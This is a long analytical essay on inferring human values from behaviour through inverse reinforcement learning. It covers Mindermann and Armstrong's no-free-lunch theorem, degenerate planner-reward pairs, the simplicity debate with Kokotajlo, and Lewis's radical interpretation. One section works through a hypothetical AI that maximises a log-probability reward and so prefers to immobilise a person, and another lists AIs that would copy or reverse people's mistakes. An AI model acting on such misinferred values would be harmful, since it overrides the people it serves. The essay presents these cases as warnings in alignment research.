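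If the agent can be switched off, the construction must also keep the score at zero permanently after the first departure. Otherwise, the robot could gain by skipping one twitch to avoid the off switch and then twitching for years.

For the tea drinker, U assigns 1 to making tea on Monday at two minutes past ten, 1 to spilling a little of it, and so on through the record. To find out which action scores highest under U in another kitchen, the observer would first have to know what the person would do there. But the purpose of inferring values was to predict or improve on behaviour in new situations.

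We could block the construction by allowing only utility functions over snapshots, the state of the world at one time. If nothing else has changed, a person whose utility depends only on snapshots can't prefer both going from the kitchen to the hall and going back. But Shah points out that snapshots can't express everything we are interested in. People care about how things came about, such as whether a friend won a game fairly or by cheating, so the restriction would exclude some real values along with the twitching.

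Shah argues that we need further evidence to infer goals, such as facts about how people build AI systems and what they want the systems for. He does not conclude that nothing has goals. An observer of people has a similar problem. Some utility function always fits the record of a person's behaviour, so the fit is no evidence that the person has the goal it describes.

### What an AI would do with the physical reward

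Suppose an AI takes R(s,s') = log p(s'|s) to be what a person values and tries to maximise the total of R over that person's future. The consequences below are derived from the formulas, not taken from a published finding.

Under deterministic laws, one next state has probability 1, and its reward is log 1 = 0. Every other state has a reward of minus infinity, but none of them occurs, because the AI can't break the laws of physics. A future in which the person recovers from an illness and one in which they die of it both score 0, so the AI has no reason to prefer either. Shah's utility function doesn't distinguish them either, because people always do what they would do given their history, and so score 1 at every step whatever happens to them.

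An AI without guidance from the person's values could still do harm. If its designers had also given it a small reward for saving electricity, that reward alone would determine what it did, including whether it kept the person's heating on.

The calculation assumes that p accounts for the AI's own influence. If the observer had fitted a deterministic p to someone whom no AI ever disturbed, almost any interference would lead to a state with zero probability under p. The AI would score minus infinity for handing the person a cup of tea, so it would have to leave them alone entirely.

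If the laws involve chance, or if the observer describes the person too coarsely to predict them exactly, the reward does rank futures. The expected reward in each step is the average of log p, which is minus the entropy of the next state, so a more predictable person scores higher. Ortega and Braun prove more generally that the expected utility of a random process is its negative entropy rate, which can't be higher than zero.

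| Person's situation | Probabilities of next states | Expected reward per step | Over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight equally likely next states | 1/8 each | −2.08 | −2,079 |
| Nearly settled habit | 0.9 and 0.1 | −0.33 | −325 |
| Rigid routine | 0.99 and 0.01 | −0.06 | −56 |
| Immobilised | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The figure −2.08 is −log 8. An AI that maximises this reward would prefer the person to be immobilised rather than free to do any of eight things, regardless of what those things are or how much the person hates being held.

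Immobilising someone may itself be an unlikely event, but the AI incurs the penalty for it only once. If p gives the event a probability of one in a million, the penalty is log 1,000,000, or 13.8. Leaving the person free incurs a penalty of 2.08 at every step, so after seven steps the total is larger than the penalty for immobilising them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total penalty for leaving the person free is 20.8, and the AI still immobilises them. With a discount factor of 0.5, the total is only about 4.2, and the AI leaves them alone.

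The same reward can describe a person who moves about freely because the agent in the construction either looks only one step ahead or gets a bonus for randomness that exactly offsets the loss of reward. Either way, it never seeks out predictable states. An AI that infers the reward and then maximises it drops the bonus. This is sensible in the kitchen, where an AI that has learned of a preference for tea will always make tea and treat the person's occasional coffee as a slip. Applied to physical states, the same procedure treats everything unpredictable about the person as a slip. If the AI kept the bonus, every state would be worth zero and it would be indifferent again.

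Perhaps a different reward function that fits the same behaviour would have better consequences. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the compatible rewards are exactly the family that Cao and colleagues described, with one member for each choice of v. They pick one member by a least-squares criterion, but say that this selects a representative and doesn't remove the ambiguity without an extra criterion. In the physical construction, the action is the next state, so the extra terms at each step are v(s) − γv(s'). Over a whole path they add up to

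$$v(s_0) - \gamma v(s_1) + \gamma v(s_1) - \gamma^2 v(s_2) + \gamma^2 v(s_2) - \dots = v(s_0)$$

provided v is bounded. The starting state s₀ is already fixed, so the AI ranks futures just as it did with v = 0 and still prefers the person immobilised. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a related result for continuous states and actions, which is the relevant case for bodies: additions of this kind give no policy an advantage over any other.

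The terms cancel only if the AI discounts the future at the same rate as the modelled person. If the observer models the person as looking one step ahead, we can add the same number to the reward of every option in a state without changing what the person chooses, because they compare only the options in that state. A far-sighted AI would steer the person towards the states with the largest added numbers. The person's behaviour does not constrain those numbers, so the AI could end up with almost any goal.

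The reward also depends on how finely the observer describes the person. The value −log 8 assumes a coarse description with eight possible next states. In a description that tracks the random motion of molecules, holding someone still would hardly reduce the entropy, because the molecules in warm tissue keep moving. The reward would probably favour making the person cold. If positions are continuous, the probabilities become densities, whose logarithms depend on the coordinates the observer chooses. It would be very strange for someone's values to depend on that choice.

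### Which steps of the argument hold

The argument behind the warning has five premises:

1. IRL reports as "values" whatever occupies the place of the reward in the model it selects.
2. The candidate models include a physical description, or an agent whose options are physical states.
3. Such a model predicts the person at least as well as an agent-shaped model does.
4. The algorithm selects a model by how well it predicts, perhaps with some preference for simplicity.
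5. What it then reports is not what the person values.

An AI that acts on the report would therefore not be acting on the person's values.

The premise about labels is correct, since Bayes' theorem applies whatever θ represents. A programmer can add checks on what θ may be, but log p would pass a check that θ ranks outcomes, because log p ranks them too.

The reported values are the wrong ones, even though a complete physical description contains information about the person's preferences. It predicts, for example, that the person will smile at the coffee and grumble when it runs out. But that information is in p as a whole, and the observer would need an agent-shaped model to extract it. The reward log p also can't help to predict anything, because the observer must already know p to write it down. Knowing that the person prefers coffee does help, because it leads to predictions about cafés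 and other people's kitchens that the observer hasn't worked out yet.

A more radical reply is that people want whatever they do, a position Steiner calls unpalatable. If that were true, nobody could make a mistake. Someone who picked up the wrong tin while half asleep would have wanted that tin, so nobody could help them do better, and someone who fell down the stairs would have got what they wanted.

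The claim about prediction holds in principle, as Dennett grants, and the log-probability agent would match the physics by construction. In practice, nobody can measure the exact state of someone's brain or run the simulation, and a crude simulator would be much worse than "likes tea" at predicting whether someone will choose tea. A statistical model, such as a neural network trained to predict the next frame of a video, is a more realistic candidate. It also supplies a p(s'|s), and it doesn't need a component for preferences.

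Whether an algorithm that favors good prediction and simplicity would select such a model depends on the formal results about planners and rewards. Watching the person in more places is a common remedy, but it doesn't help here. Cao and colleagues prove that observing someone act on the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can determine that reward up to a constant. This works when the environments respond differently to the same actions. In the physical construction, the kitchen is part of the state and choosing a state always produces that state, so a second kitchen is only another set of states in the same environment.

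The premise about candidates is the easiest to attack, because ordinary IRL doesn't satisfy it. Researchers usually specify the states, the actions and the choice rule themselves, and the algorithm infers only the reward. Cao et al. and Belomestny et al. both treat the states, actions, discount factor and λ as known, and Cao et al. also assume knowledge of each action's effects. If the actions are "make tea" and "make coffee", the algorithm can get the preference wrong, but it can't return the gravitational constant or conclude that someone prefers to fall. The warning would therefore be mistaken as a criticism of existing IRL methods, but Steiner gives it as a reason to use only agent-shaped models of humans, and researchers who specify the actions by hand already do something close to that.

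The risk arises when the algorithm learns parts of the model that researchers normally supply. Researchers might have it learn the choice rule because people aren't Boltzmann-rational, or learn the options from raw recordings because nobody can list everything a person could do in a day. Each of these changes enlarges the set of candidate models, and nothing excludes a physical description from a broad enough set.

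Text is an intermediate case. When researchers apply IRL to language models, the action is the next word, and its log-probability serves as a reward for writing what people usually write next. Writers can choose their words, so this case is very different from the laws of physics. But the reward would combine what people meant to say with their clichés and spelling mistakes, and an AI that maximised it would favour predictable text, just as the physical reward favours predictable people.

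Requiring a learned model to have options, beliefs, preferences and a selection rule wouldn't exclude the physical reward, because the log-probability agent has all four. The requirement also has to specify which options are really open to a person. In ordinary IRL, the researcher supplies that knowledge by writing the list of actions.

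## Why good fit and simplicity do not select the intended values

Listing the actions by hand keeps the laws of physics out of a person's reward function, but many other wrong reward functions remain possible. An algorithm that has to learn both how a person chooses and what they value needs a way to pick one model from all those that match the behaviour. The natural criteria are accuracy and simplicity. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that any reward function can be part of a model that fits the behaviour perfectly, and argue that simplicity would tend to pick a wrong one. The proof about accuracy is short and hard to dispute. The case against simplicity is partly a theorem and partly a conjecture, and critics have challenged the conjecture.

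### Compatible pairs

Mindermann and Armstrong make the observer's task as easy as they can. Their observer knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further watching would teach it nothing. The policy picks one definite action in each state, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. A planner p takes in a reward function and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if

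$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose someone makes a morning drink in one of two states, alert or half asleep. When alert they make coffee. When half asleep they make tea, because the tea tin stands in front. Most of us would say that this person prefers coffee and makes a mistake when half asleep. Call that account the intended pair. Its reward function gives coffee 1 and tea 0 in both states, and its planner picks the better drink when the person is alert and takes the front tin when they are half asleep. (Mindermann and Armstrong call such a pair "reasonable", meaning compatible with human judgements about rationality.)

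Their no-free-lunch theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that returns π for every reward function. Observing the policy therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. It only rules out planners that could never produce that policy.

The result doesn't depend on including a planner that ignores the reward. In the two-state kitchen, suppose the reward function only records which drink the person prefers in each state. There are then four possible rankings and four possible policies. A planner assigns a policy to each ranking, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners. For any one ranking, a compatible planner must return the observed policy for that ranking but may return any of the four policies for each of the other three. That leaves 4³ = 64 planners, only one of which ignores the reward. An observer who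 starts with all planners and rankings equally likely therefore gives each ranking a probability of one quarter both before and after learning the entire policy.

This ambiguity is worse than the familiar ones in IRL. Doubling every reward doesn't change the person's preferences, so that ambiguity is harmless. Others disappear if the observer sees an optimal agent act in enough different environments. But when the planner is unknown, observing more environments doesn't help, because it only gives the observer a longer policy, and the theorem holds for policies of any length.

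How badly could an AI do if it acted under this ignorance? Mindermann and Armstrong measure the damage by regret, the gap between the best achievable total reward and what policy π achieves:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) = V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s)$$

They use a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy the AI follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function. In the kitchen, the largest possible regret for one drink is 2, when the person gets a drink worth −1 instead of one worth 1. An AI that always makes coffee risks a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin instead, its average regret is 1 when the person's preference is that extreme, whichever drink they prefer, and no policy can guarantee a lower average.

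### The degenerate pairs

Some compatible pairs are especially easy to construct from the policy alone. Mindermann and Armstrong describe three, which they call degenerate:

- The greedy pair rewards whatever the person does. Its reward function gives 1 to the action the policy picks in each state and 0 to every other action, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. (This is Shah's utility function again, with states in place of histories.)
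- The indifferent pair has a reward of zero for everything and a planner that returns the observed policy whatever the reward.
- The anti-greedy pair gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and its planner takes the action with the lowest reward.

Another pair reverses the intended one, so the person likes tea and, when alert, picks what they like less. The table shows what an AI would do for this person if it believed each pair and maximised that pair's reward.

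| Pair | Reward for coffee / tea when alert | Reward for coffee / tea when half asleep | What the AI makes: alert, half asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | coffee, coffee |
| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | coffee, tea |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | anything |
| Anti-greedy | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | tea, coffee |
| Reversed intended | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | tea, tea |

All five pairs predict the person's behaviour perfectly, and the last column contains all four possible policies. The AI might correct the person's mistake, copy it, do the opposite of everything they do, or take away the coffee they enjoy when alert.

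The degenerate pairs also describe human error very simply. The person never makes a mistake under the greedy and indifferent pairs, and loses one unit of reward at every step under the anti-greedy pair. The person can be right on some mornings and wrong on others only under the intended pair and its reversal.

Requiring an agent-shaped model removes some of these pairs. The indifferent planner doesn't use the reward, and the anti-greedy planner steers away from it, so the reward doesn't play the role of preferences in either pair. The reversed intended pair fails for the same reason. But the greedy pair remains, because its planner steers towards the reward. An AI that accepted this pair would hand a cup of tea to a half-asleep coffee drinker.

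In a question-and-answer session after a talk by Armstrong, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan suggested that the problem comes from counting anything that affects decisions as a preference. He said we have a richer notion of preference, on which preferring something makes a person more inclined to choose it. Armstrong agreed that a richer notion is necessary, but thought that each such requirement rules out a huge number of possibilities and still leaves far too many.

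### What a preference for simplicity can do

Many theories can fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Kolmogorov complexity, written K, makes this rule exact. It is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A simplicity prior gives each candidate a probability proportional to 2 to the power −K, so every extra bit halves the probability. The greedy pair looks improbable under this prior, because its reward function seems to need a separate entry for every state of the person's life.

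It doesn't need those entries, because a program can compute them. Take the shortest program that produces any compatible pair (p, R). Add an instruction to apply p to R, which gives the policy π, and another that builds the greedy reward from π and attaches the greedy planner. These additions are short, whatever the person is like. In most programming languages, picking the action with the highest reward takes a loop and a comparison. If the additions take at most c bits, then

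$$K(\text{greedy pair}) \le K(p, R) + c$$

The same construction works for the indifferent and anti-greedy pairs, so all three are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair, however complicated the person is. Reversing a pair also takes few bits, so the reversed intended pair is within c bits of the intended one.

The theorem depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the intended pair and every other pair requires a very long program. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by assuming a "reasonable" one, in which the added instructions are short. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. They also extend the results to measures of complexity that count running time.

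A pair can be within c bits of the shortest description and still be longer than the intended pair. Suppose, using invented lengths, that the intended pair for a coffee drinker takes 40 bits and that building the greedy pair from a known policy takes another 10. If the intended pair is the shortest way to produce the behaviour, the greedy pair takes 50 bits and the simplicity prior favours the intended pair by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. But if the rule "coffee when alert, otherwise the front tin", which mentions no preferences, takes only 25 bits, the greedy pair takes 35 bits and the prior favours it by 32 to 1. So simplicity picks the wrong values only if there is a sufficiently short way to produce the behaviour without using the intended pair.

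### Is the intended pair longer?

Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the intended pair is well above the minimum length, though they call their arguments mostly qualitative. A formal definition of "reasonable" would nearly solve the problem, because an algorithm could then search for the pair that met it.

Their main argument is that human error takes a great deal of information to describe. In a well-known experiment on what psychologists call anchoring, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. An intended pair has to specify how strong this effect is for the particular person being modelled, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It has to do the same for overconfidence, bad planning and every other bias, in every state. Noticing that a friend is being irrational may be hard to program even though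 people find it easy, as was the case with recognising faces.

Mindermann and Armstrong add that much of this information isn't in the person's behaviour. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same acts. In experiments on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even people's reports of their own values shift with the order of the questions. A judgement about which of someone's actions are mistakes therefore contains information about whoever makes it. They also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked, without success, for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

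*Preferences and biases, the information argument* sums up the case as the claim that human biases and preferences together contain more information than human behaviour does. A commenter doubted this because behaviour contains a lot of detail unrelated to what anyone wants. The reply was that "humans are always fully rational" also explains all of that detail, and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. Calling it strictly simpler assumes the point in dispute, because the fully rational explanation still has to specify the behaviour, and the shortest way to do that might be to describe the person's real preferences and biases.

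### The parallel with physics

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, wrote a detailed reply centred on this possibility. His Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is that no description of the person's behaviour is shorter than one that derives it from the intended pair. The theorem is consistent with this hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the degenerate pairs are built from the intended one and are slightly longer, as in the 50-bit case.

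Kokotajlo argues that none of the informal arguments counts much against the hypothesis. The intended pair may be very complex, but a person's behaviour is also complex, so the shortest program for that behaviour could be equally long. A description can also contain more information than the behaviour without being longer. For example, the law of gravity plus a starting speed is much shorter than a table of a thrown ball's heights at a thousand moments, although it also implies what would have happened on a harder throw. Finally, he thinks the long search for a simple method is weak evidence, because nobody has searched by running through all possible programs from the shortest upwards.

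Kokotajlo then applies the same reasoning to physics. Let C be the initial conditions of the universe, L its laws and E everything that ever happens, so that L(C) = E. Degenerate pairs also satisfy this equation, such as an empty void with the law "then E happens", or E itself with a law that does nothing. A program can build both pairs from the true laws with little added complexity. The true laws are complicated, they contain information that E lacks, and physicists haven't finished finding them. If these points show that simplicity can't find a person's values, they should also show that it can't find the laws of physics. Kokotajlo allows that this conclusion may be true, but he expects the argument to leave most philosophers of science unconvinced, including those who already accept the conclusion.

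Armstrong replied that physicists want to predict events, which corresponds to learning a person's policy, and everyone agrees that simplicity helps with that. Inferring the person's values requires the further step of dividing the policy into a planner and a reward. With unlimited data and computing power, physicists would be finished, but an observer of people would still have to make this division.

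Kokotajlo answered that physicists do need to divide events into laws and conditions, because they also ask what would have happened under different conditions. Someone might ask whether posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have led to a launch. Degenerate laws can be as misleading here as degenerate values. Under the law "then E happens", for example, changing the conditions has no effect, so posting the codes would have been harmless.

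He is right that both fields need a division, but another participant in the discussion explained that the evidence for it is much better in physics. A law of nature takes one state of the world to the next, so the history of the world contains an enormous number of examples of the law applied to different inputs. If we throw a ball at a hundred speeds, we see the same law applied a hundred times. A planner takes in a whole reward function and returns a whole policy. We see only one policy for each person and never see the reward function that produced it, so we have at most half of one example.

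Pooling data from many people helps only partly. If everyone shares one planner and people behave differently, the indifferent planner is ruled out, because it returns the same policy for every reward. But the greedy planner still fits everyone, with a separate greedy reward for each person, and so does the reversal of the intended planner. The assumption of a shared planner is also implausible, because it implies that everyone makes the same mistakes.

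A different commenter argued that if simplicity finds laws that can answer questions about alternative histories, this is probably because physics does run on a simple rule that holds under all conditions. By contrast, the commenter would be astonished if people "actually" had a reward in their heads that they were trying to maximise. Without such a mechanism, it would be a coincidence if the intended pair were the shortest, because many compatible pairs have about the same complexity.

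Kokotajlo objected that "similar complexity" is not "the same complexity". We can always add a pointless complication to a good theory, but the complicated version is longer, so a search for the shortest theory won't select it. This answers the argument from numbers only if the rival pairs are complicated versions of the intended pair, and whether they are depends on how the brain produces behaviour.

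The longest exchange was about a person's biases. Armstrong observed that the intended pair determines both the policy and a record of how far each action falls short of the best one, so its description must be at least as long as the shortest program that outputs both. Either some simple procedure derives the record of mistakes from the policy, then, or the intended pair's description is considerably longer than the policy's. Kokotajlo said that this begs the question, because under his hypothesis the shortest program for the policy already contains the planner and the reward. Armstrong granted that a simple derivation might exist, but said that nobody has found one and that the claim needs support.

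Neither Armstrong nor Kokotajlo has a proof, but Armstrong's conjecture seems more likely to be true. The shortest program for a person's behaviour would presumably resemble a model of a brain and body, and there is no particular reason for it to split into parts we would call values and mistakes. Kokotajlo himself doesn't believe the hypothesis he defends. He expects better theories of the mind to have many components, and people to argue over which of them an AI should serve and which it should improve on. But he is right that the paper did not rule the hypothesis out. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that simplicity doesn't guarantee the intended values, and made it plausible, but did not prove, that simplicity would select others.

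### Why a minus sign matters more for values

The reversed intended pair causes trouble even if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true. He suspected that this argument also proves too much, since one can reverse parts of any theory so that the changes cancel out. For example, if Benjamin Franklin had chosen the opposite convention for charge, we would call electrons positive and protons negative, and every prediction in physics would be the same. No experiment could tell us which label is correct, but physicists don't consider this a problem.

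*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why physicists needn't worry about two theories that make identical predictions. No data will ever change the theories' relative probability, but in practice either one will do for predicting. Preferences are different because an AI would act on them, making coffee if it believed the intended pair and tea if it believed the reversal.

Suppose the extra minus signs take four bits. The simplicity prior then favours the intended pair over its reversal by 16 to 1, which would be enough for an AI that maximises expected reward to make coffee. But that four-bit difference depends on the programming language in which the pairs are written. Much machine-learning software is written to minimise a loss, and in a language whose basic operation picks the smallest number, the reversed pair could easily be shorter. The AI would then make tea.

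### Normative assumptions

People nevertheless judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people must share some assumptions beyond simplicity, and call these normative assumptions. They are beliefs about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that no amount of behaviour could establish by itself.

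Two of them are enough for the coffee drinker:

1. When alert, the person picks the drink they prefer.
2. Being half asleep doesn't change which drink they prefer.

There were four possible rankings. The person makes coffee when alert, so the assumption about alertness leaves the two in which they prefer coffee when alert. The assumption about sleepiness excludes the ranking that changes between states, so the person must prefer coffee in both, and making tea when half asleep is a mistake. The assumptions also exclude the zero reward of the indifferent pair, since it contains no preference for the person to act on. The observer has inferred both what the person wants and where they go wrong, from behaviour that was compatible with every reward function without these assumptions.

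Other assumptions imply different preferences. If the person always picks the drink they prefer, then they prefer tea when half asleep, which is the greedy pair again. If people instead show their real tastes when they are too tired to think about work or appearances, then this person prefers tea in both states and drinks coffee only because of the working day. That theory about people isn't silly, and it fits the record of drinks perfectly. Armstrong says in his talk that the values a system learns depend on the assumptions built into it, whether or not anyone has stated them.

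The assumptions need not be certain. Suppose the observer thinks that alert people pick their preferred drink 95% of the time, and that half-asleep people take the front tin whatever they prefer. Then a preference for coffee gets a probability of 0.95, starting from even odds. The remaining 5% is the probability that the person consistently chooses badly even when alert. Watching more mornings won't reduce it, because the observer already knows the whole policy.

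Simplicity becomes more useful once such normative assumptions have narrowed the possible explanations to a small set. Kokotajlo gives the example of someone who donates a little to charity, conspicuously and to ineffective causes. We could suppose that they want to help the poor and add a separate excuse for each oddity, or that they want other people to think they care. Most of us find the second explanation more convincing because it is simpler. But in both cases we have already assumed that the person acts more or less sensibly on what they want, so we have not considered that they might hate being admired and be very bad at avoiding it.

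One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply proposed requiring the pair to fit what people say about themselves, such as "if I were more rational, I would be exercising now", or a sincere assurance that their reward function isn't empty. Armstrong answered that a statement is one more piece of behaviour, which the greedy pair explains by rewarding the person for making it. To treat the words as evidence about preferences, the observer has to assume that people mostly know what they want and tell the truth about it. That assumption is often good, but it fails in familiar cases, such as a smoker who claims to be able to stop at any time.

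A weaker assumption is that people learn from experience. Another online commenter imagined a small child who repeatedly chooses between a cupcake and a cricket. At first the child eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth time it reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. If people tend to move towards what they prefer as they gain practice, the child prefers the cupcake, and the early choices were mistakes. This inference doesn't require the child to have ever been fully rational. If the coffee drinker moved the coffee tin to the front after a few bad mornings, that would be similar evidence. The assumption works poorly for addictions, because a person may smoke more and more reliably over the years while wishing they had never begun.

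Banning the degenerate pairs one at a time would not work. Armstrong estimated that two bits of information would exclude them, but other pairs almost as bad would still fit, such as one whose planner is greedy everywhere except in a few unimportant states. To exclude all of those, the observer would practically have to specify the intended pair.

He would prefer to find a small set of assumptions that lets a machine use what people have already written. Psychology contains a vast number of judgements about which behaviours are biases, but to an algorithm without any assumptions these are only text. He guesses that the first 2% of the work will be the hardest. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that telling an AI that already understands human concepts to take a collection of psychology research as roughly true might supply most of what is missing. Its author said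 this would not lead to the right assumptions, but expected it to come closer than other approaches. The AI would also inherit psychology's disagreements about what is rational, including those over the Allais paradox.

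## What full physical knowledge or accurate prediction leaves undecided

Mindermann and Armstrong's observer knows everything a person would do but nothing about how the person's brain produces that behavior. Looking inside the brain might show which actions are mistakes. The philosopher David Lewis considered the extreme case in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), where an observer knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means.

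### Every physical fact about Karl

Lewis calls the physical facts about Karl P. They include how he moves, what light and sound reach him, and the mass and charge of every particle in his body, now and in the past. They also include facts about cause and effect, so the observer knows what Karl's hand would have done if the coffee tin had been empty. But P describes Karl only as a physical system. It includes the path of his fingers and the force they exert, but not the fact that he is signing a cheque.

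Lewis wasn't looking for a practical way to find out about people. He assumed that the physical facts settle what Karl wants as far as anything does, so two physically identical Karls would want the same things. He wanted to know which principles lead from the physical facts to the desires, and he took them from the common-sense theory of persons that everybody already uses. He lists six:

- Charity: Karl believes and wants roughly what we would in his place, given his evidence and upbringing.
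- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: he mostly tries to say what is true in his language, and expects the people he talks to to do the same.
- Generativity: the meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules.
- Manifestation: what he says normally shows what he believes.
- Triangle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

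Rationalization is the closest of these to the human model in IRL. Of the different ways Karl could behave at a given moment, the one he chooses should have the highest expected utility according to the beliefs and desires we attribute to him. This excludes the reversed pair, in which a person likes tea and picks what he likes less, but not the greedy pair, since we can always say that Karl raised his arm because he wanted his arm to go up. Lewis also asks only for a "suitable" set of alternatives, which leaves open which bodily movements count as Karl's options.

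The principle of charity counts against the greedy pair. It requires a single set of basic values that would lead to approximately our desires if combined with our beliefs, and to approximately Karl's desires if combined with his. Hardly anyone values a particular arm movement for its own sake at 10:02 on a Monday, so we shouldn't attribute that value to Karl, as the greedy pair does, without a special reason. The word "approximately" allows for differences in upbringing, since Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel.

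Nothing in P implies that Karl's desires resemble ours or that his actions make sense given those desires. Lewis treats these assumptions as principles that partly define what "belief" and "desire" mean. He excludes scientific findings that go beyond common sense from the principles, because adopting them would change the subject. More neuroscience could therefore change which desires fit Karl best, but it couldn't replace the principles.

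Charity also relies on the interpreter's own opinions about what is worth wanting. Lewis admits this and asks whether we should instead rely on opinions we don't hold. That is a fair answer when one human interprets another, but a machine that applied charity using its own opinions would attribute its own values to Karl, whatever they were. Its programmers would have to give it a rough account of human values before it could infer Karl's in detail. This isn't hopelessly circular, because a short list of common desires, such as Dennett's survival, food and comfort, might be enough to start from.

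Karl's speech doesn't solve the problem, because we need an extra assumption to use it as evidence. The philosopher Donald Davidson proposed starting from the sentences a person accepts as true. Lewis preferred to start from all of Karl's behaviour, including his speech, and work out the meanings afterwards. If Karl shouts "Ionlay!", we can take it as a warning about a lion only if we also assume that he wants to avoid shouting it when there is no lion, and that he expects the same of his neighbours. This assumption is the principle of truthfulness.

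In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis decided that the complete facts about Karl are not enough, because we also need facts about other people. He compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in 58Cs generally. Suppose the same state has different effects in one defective machine. If we studied only that machine, we would have no reason to connect the state with the number, but we would still say the number is in the register. In the same way, a brain state might be a desire for coffee because of what it does in most people, even if it leads to odd behaviour in Karl.

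This gives an observer one way to recognise a mistake, since Karl's unusual behaviour no longer has to reflect unusual desires. But the observer must now choose which group counts as Karl's kind. Lewis concedes that this may be unclear, and different groups could imply different desires.

Lewis accepts that a compulsive thief may have desires so confused that several imperfect interpretations fit equally well. He does not accept that two different interpretations could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. He writes that a proof of this would only show that we had not found all the constraints. He calls this view a credo and gives no argument for it. If he is right, Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem shows that behaviour and simplicity are not enough constraints, which is also their view.

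### Putting labels on a brain

Armstrong uses the example of a robot to break down the inference from behaviour to values into steps. Someone with black-box access can test the robot in any situation and learn its whole policy, but can't read its program. Someone with white-box access can also follow the program as it runs, but in this example random strings have replaced all the names in the code. Structured white-box access restores meaningful names, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

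Many programs produce the same behaviour, if only because a programmer can always add calculations that do nothing, and many sets of labels fit a single program. Armstrong thinks simplicity works well for choosing among the programs but badly for choosing among the labels. If two modules both receive observations and both feed into a third, we can swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing the diagram. We can also redraw the boundaries so that the "preferences" are only a wire and the "action selector" does all the computation. This labelling is the indifferent pair again, and it is simpler to describe than the sensible one because nobody has to specify where the real boundaries are.

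P would give an observer white-box access to Karl and more, but it lacks the labels. Armstrong suggests adding assumptions about how beliefs and preferences differ. For example, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, and a sudden change in them often comes with a personal crisis. With enough such assumptions, only something that was clearly a preference would fit the label "preference". He doesn't know how many it would take. A few might be enough, or beliefs, preferences and biases may be so entangled in the brain that even a long list of examples wouldn't separate them.

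A commenter doubted that simplicity is so unhelpful here, because dividing a program into reusable parts usually makes it shorter. For example, hockey teams change ends at the start of the second period, and a match is much easier to describe if the description separates each team's goal from how it plays. An AI searching for a short description should then discover preferences by itself. Armstrong answered that the division that gives the shortest description probably isn't the one between preferences and everything else, though he thought the question worth testing. Hockey also offers evidence that is rare in people's lives, because changing ends reverses a team's goal without changing its skills, so we see the same planner with two different rewards.

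A correct label wouldn't settle what is preferred. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) discusses a standard example from philosophy, a frog that snaps at a small dark metal ball flying past. The frog might be after a fly, food, or any small dark moving thing, and its brain activity at that moment fits all three. Petersen sympathises with Dennett's view that there may be no exact answer, but argues that a richer connection with the world narrows the possibilities. Like swapping the tea and coffee tins, repeatedly giving the frog metal balls tests what it is after. If it leaves for another pond, it is more plausibly after flies.

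### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano gives the observer less information than Lewis does, but unlimited computing power. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, the observer has a table of what a person would do after making any possible sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He believes even this problem is far from solved.

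Christiano thinks the hard part is separating a person's mistakes from the rest of their behaviour. Random noise is a poor model of those mistakes, because human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If we asked in a principled way what the brain is optimising, he thinks the most likely single answer would be something like reproductive success, which isn't what we want to learn. He expects a good account of human error to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour. Training a model for accuracy can't provide that account, because it only produces mimicry.

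This also explains why IRL can succeed on small problems. When someone drives from one place to another, they act fairly rationally, and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Christiano doubts that the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company. He expects ordinary progress in AI to make machines good at predicting people, so he is most interested in what would still be missing at that point. Cognitive science might supply it, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

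In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong makes the stronger claim that a superintelligent AI could watch every video feed in the world, predict people perfectly, and still conclude that they are fully rational. In his view "it would not be wrong", because attributing particular preferences to someone is an interpretation we adopt for a purpose. Armstrong's purpose is to identify preferences that an AI could satisfy, whereas Dennett adopts the intentional stance to predict behavior.

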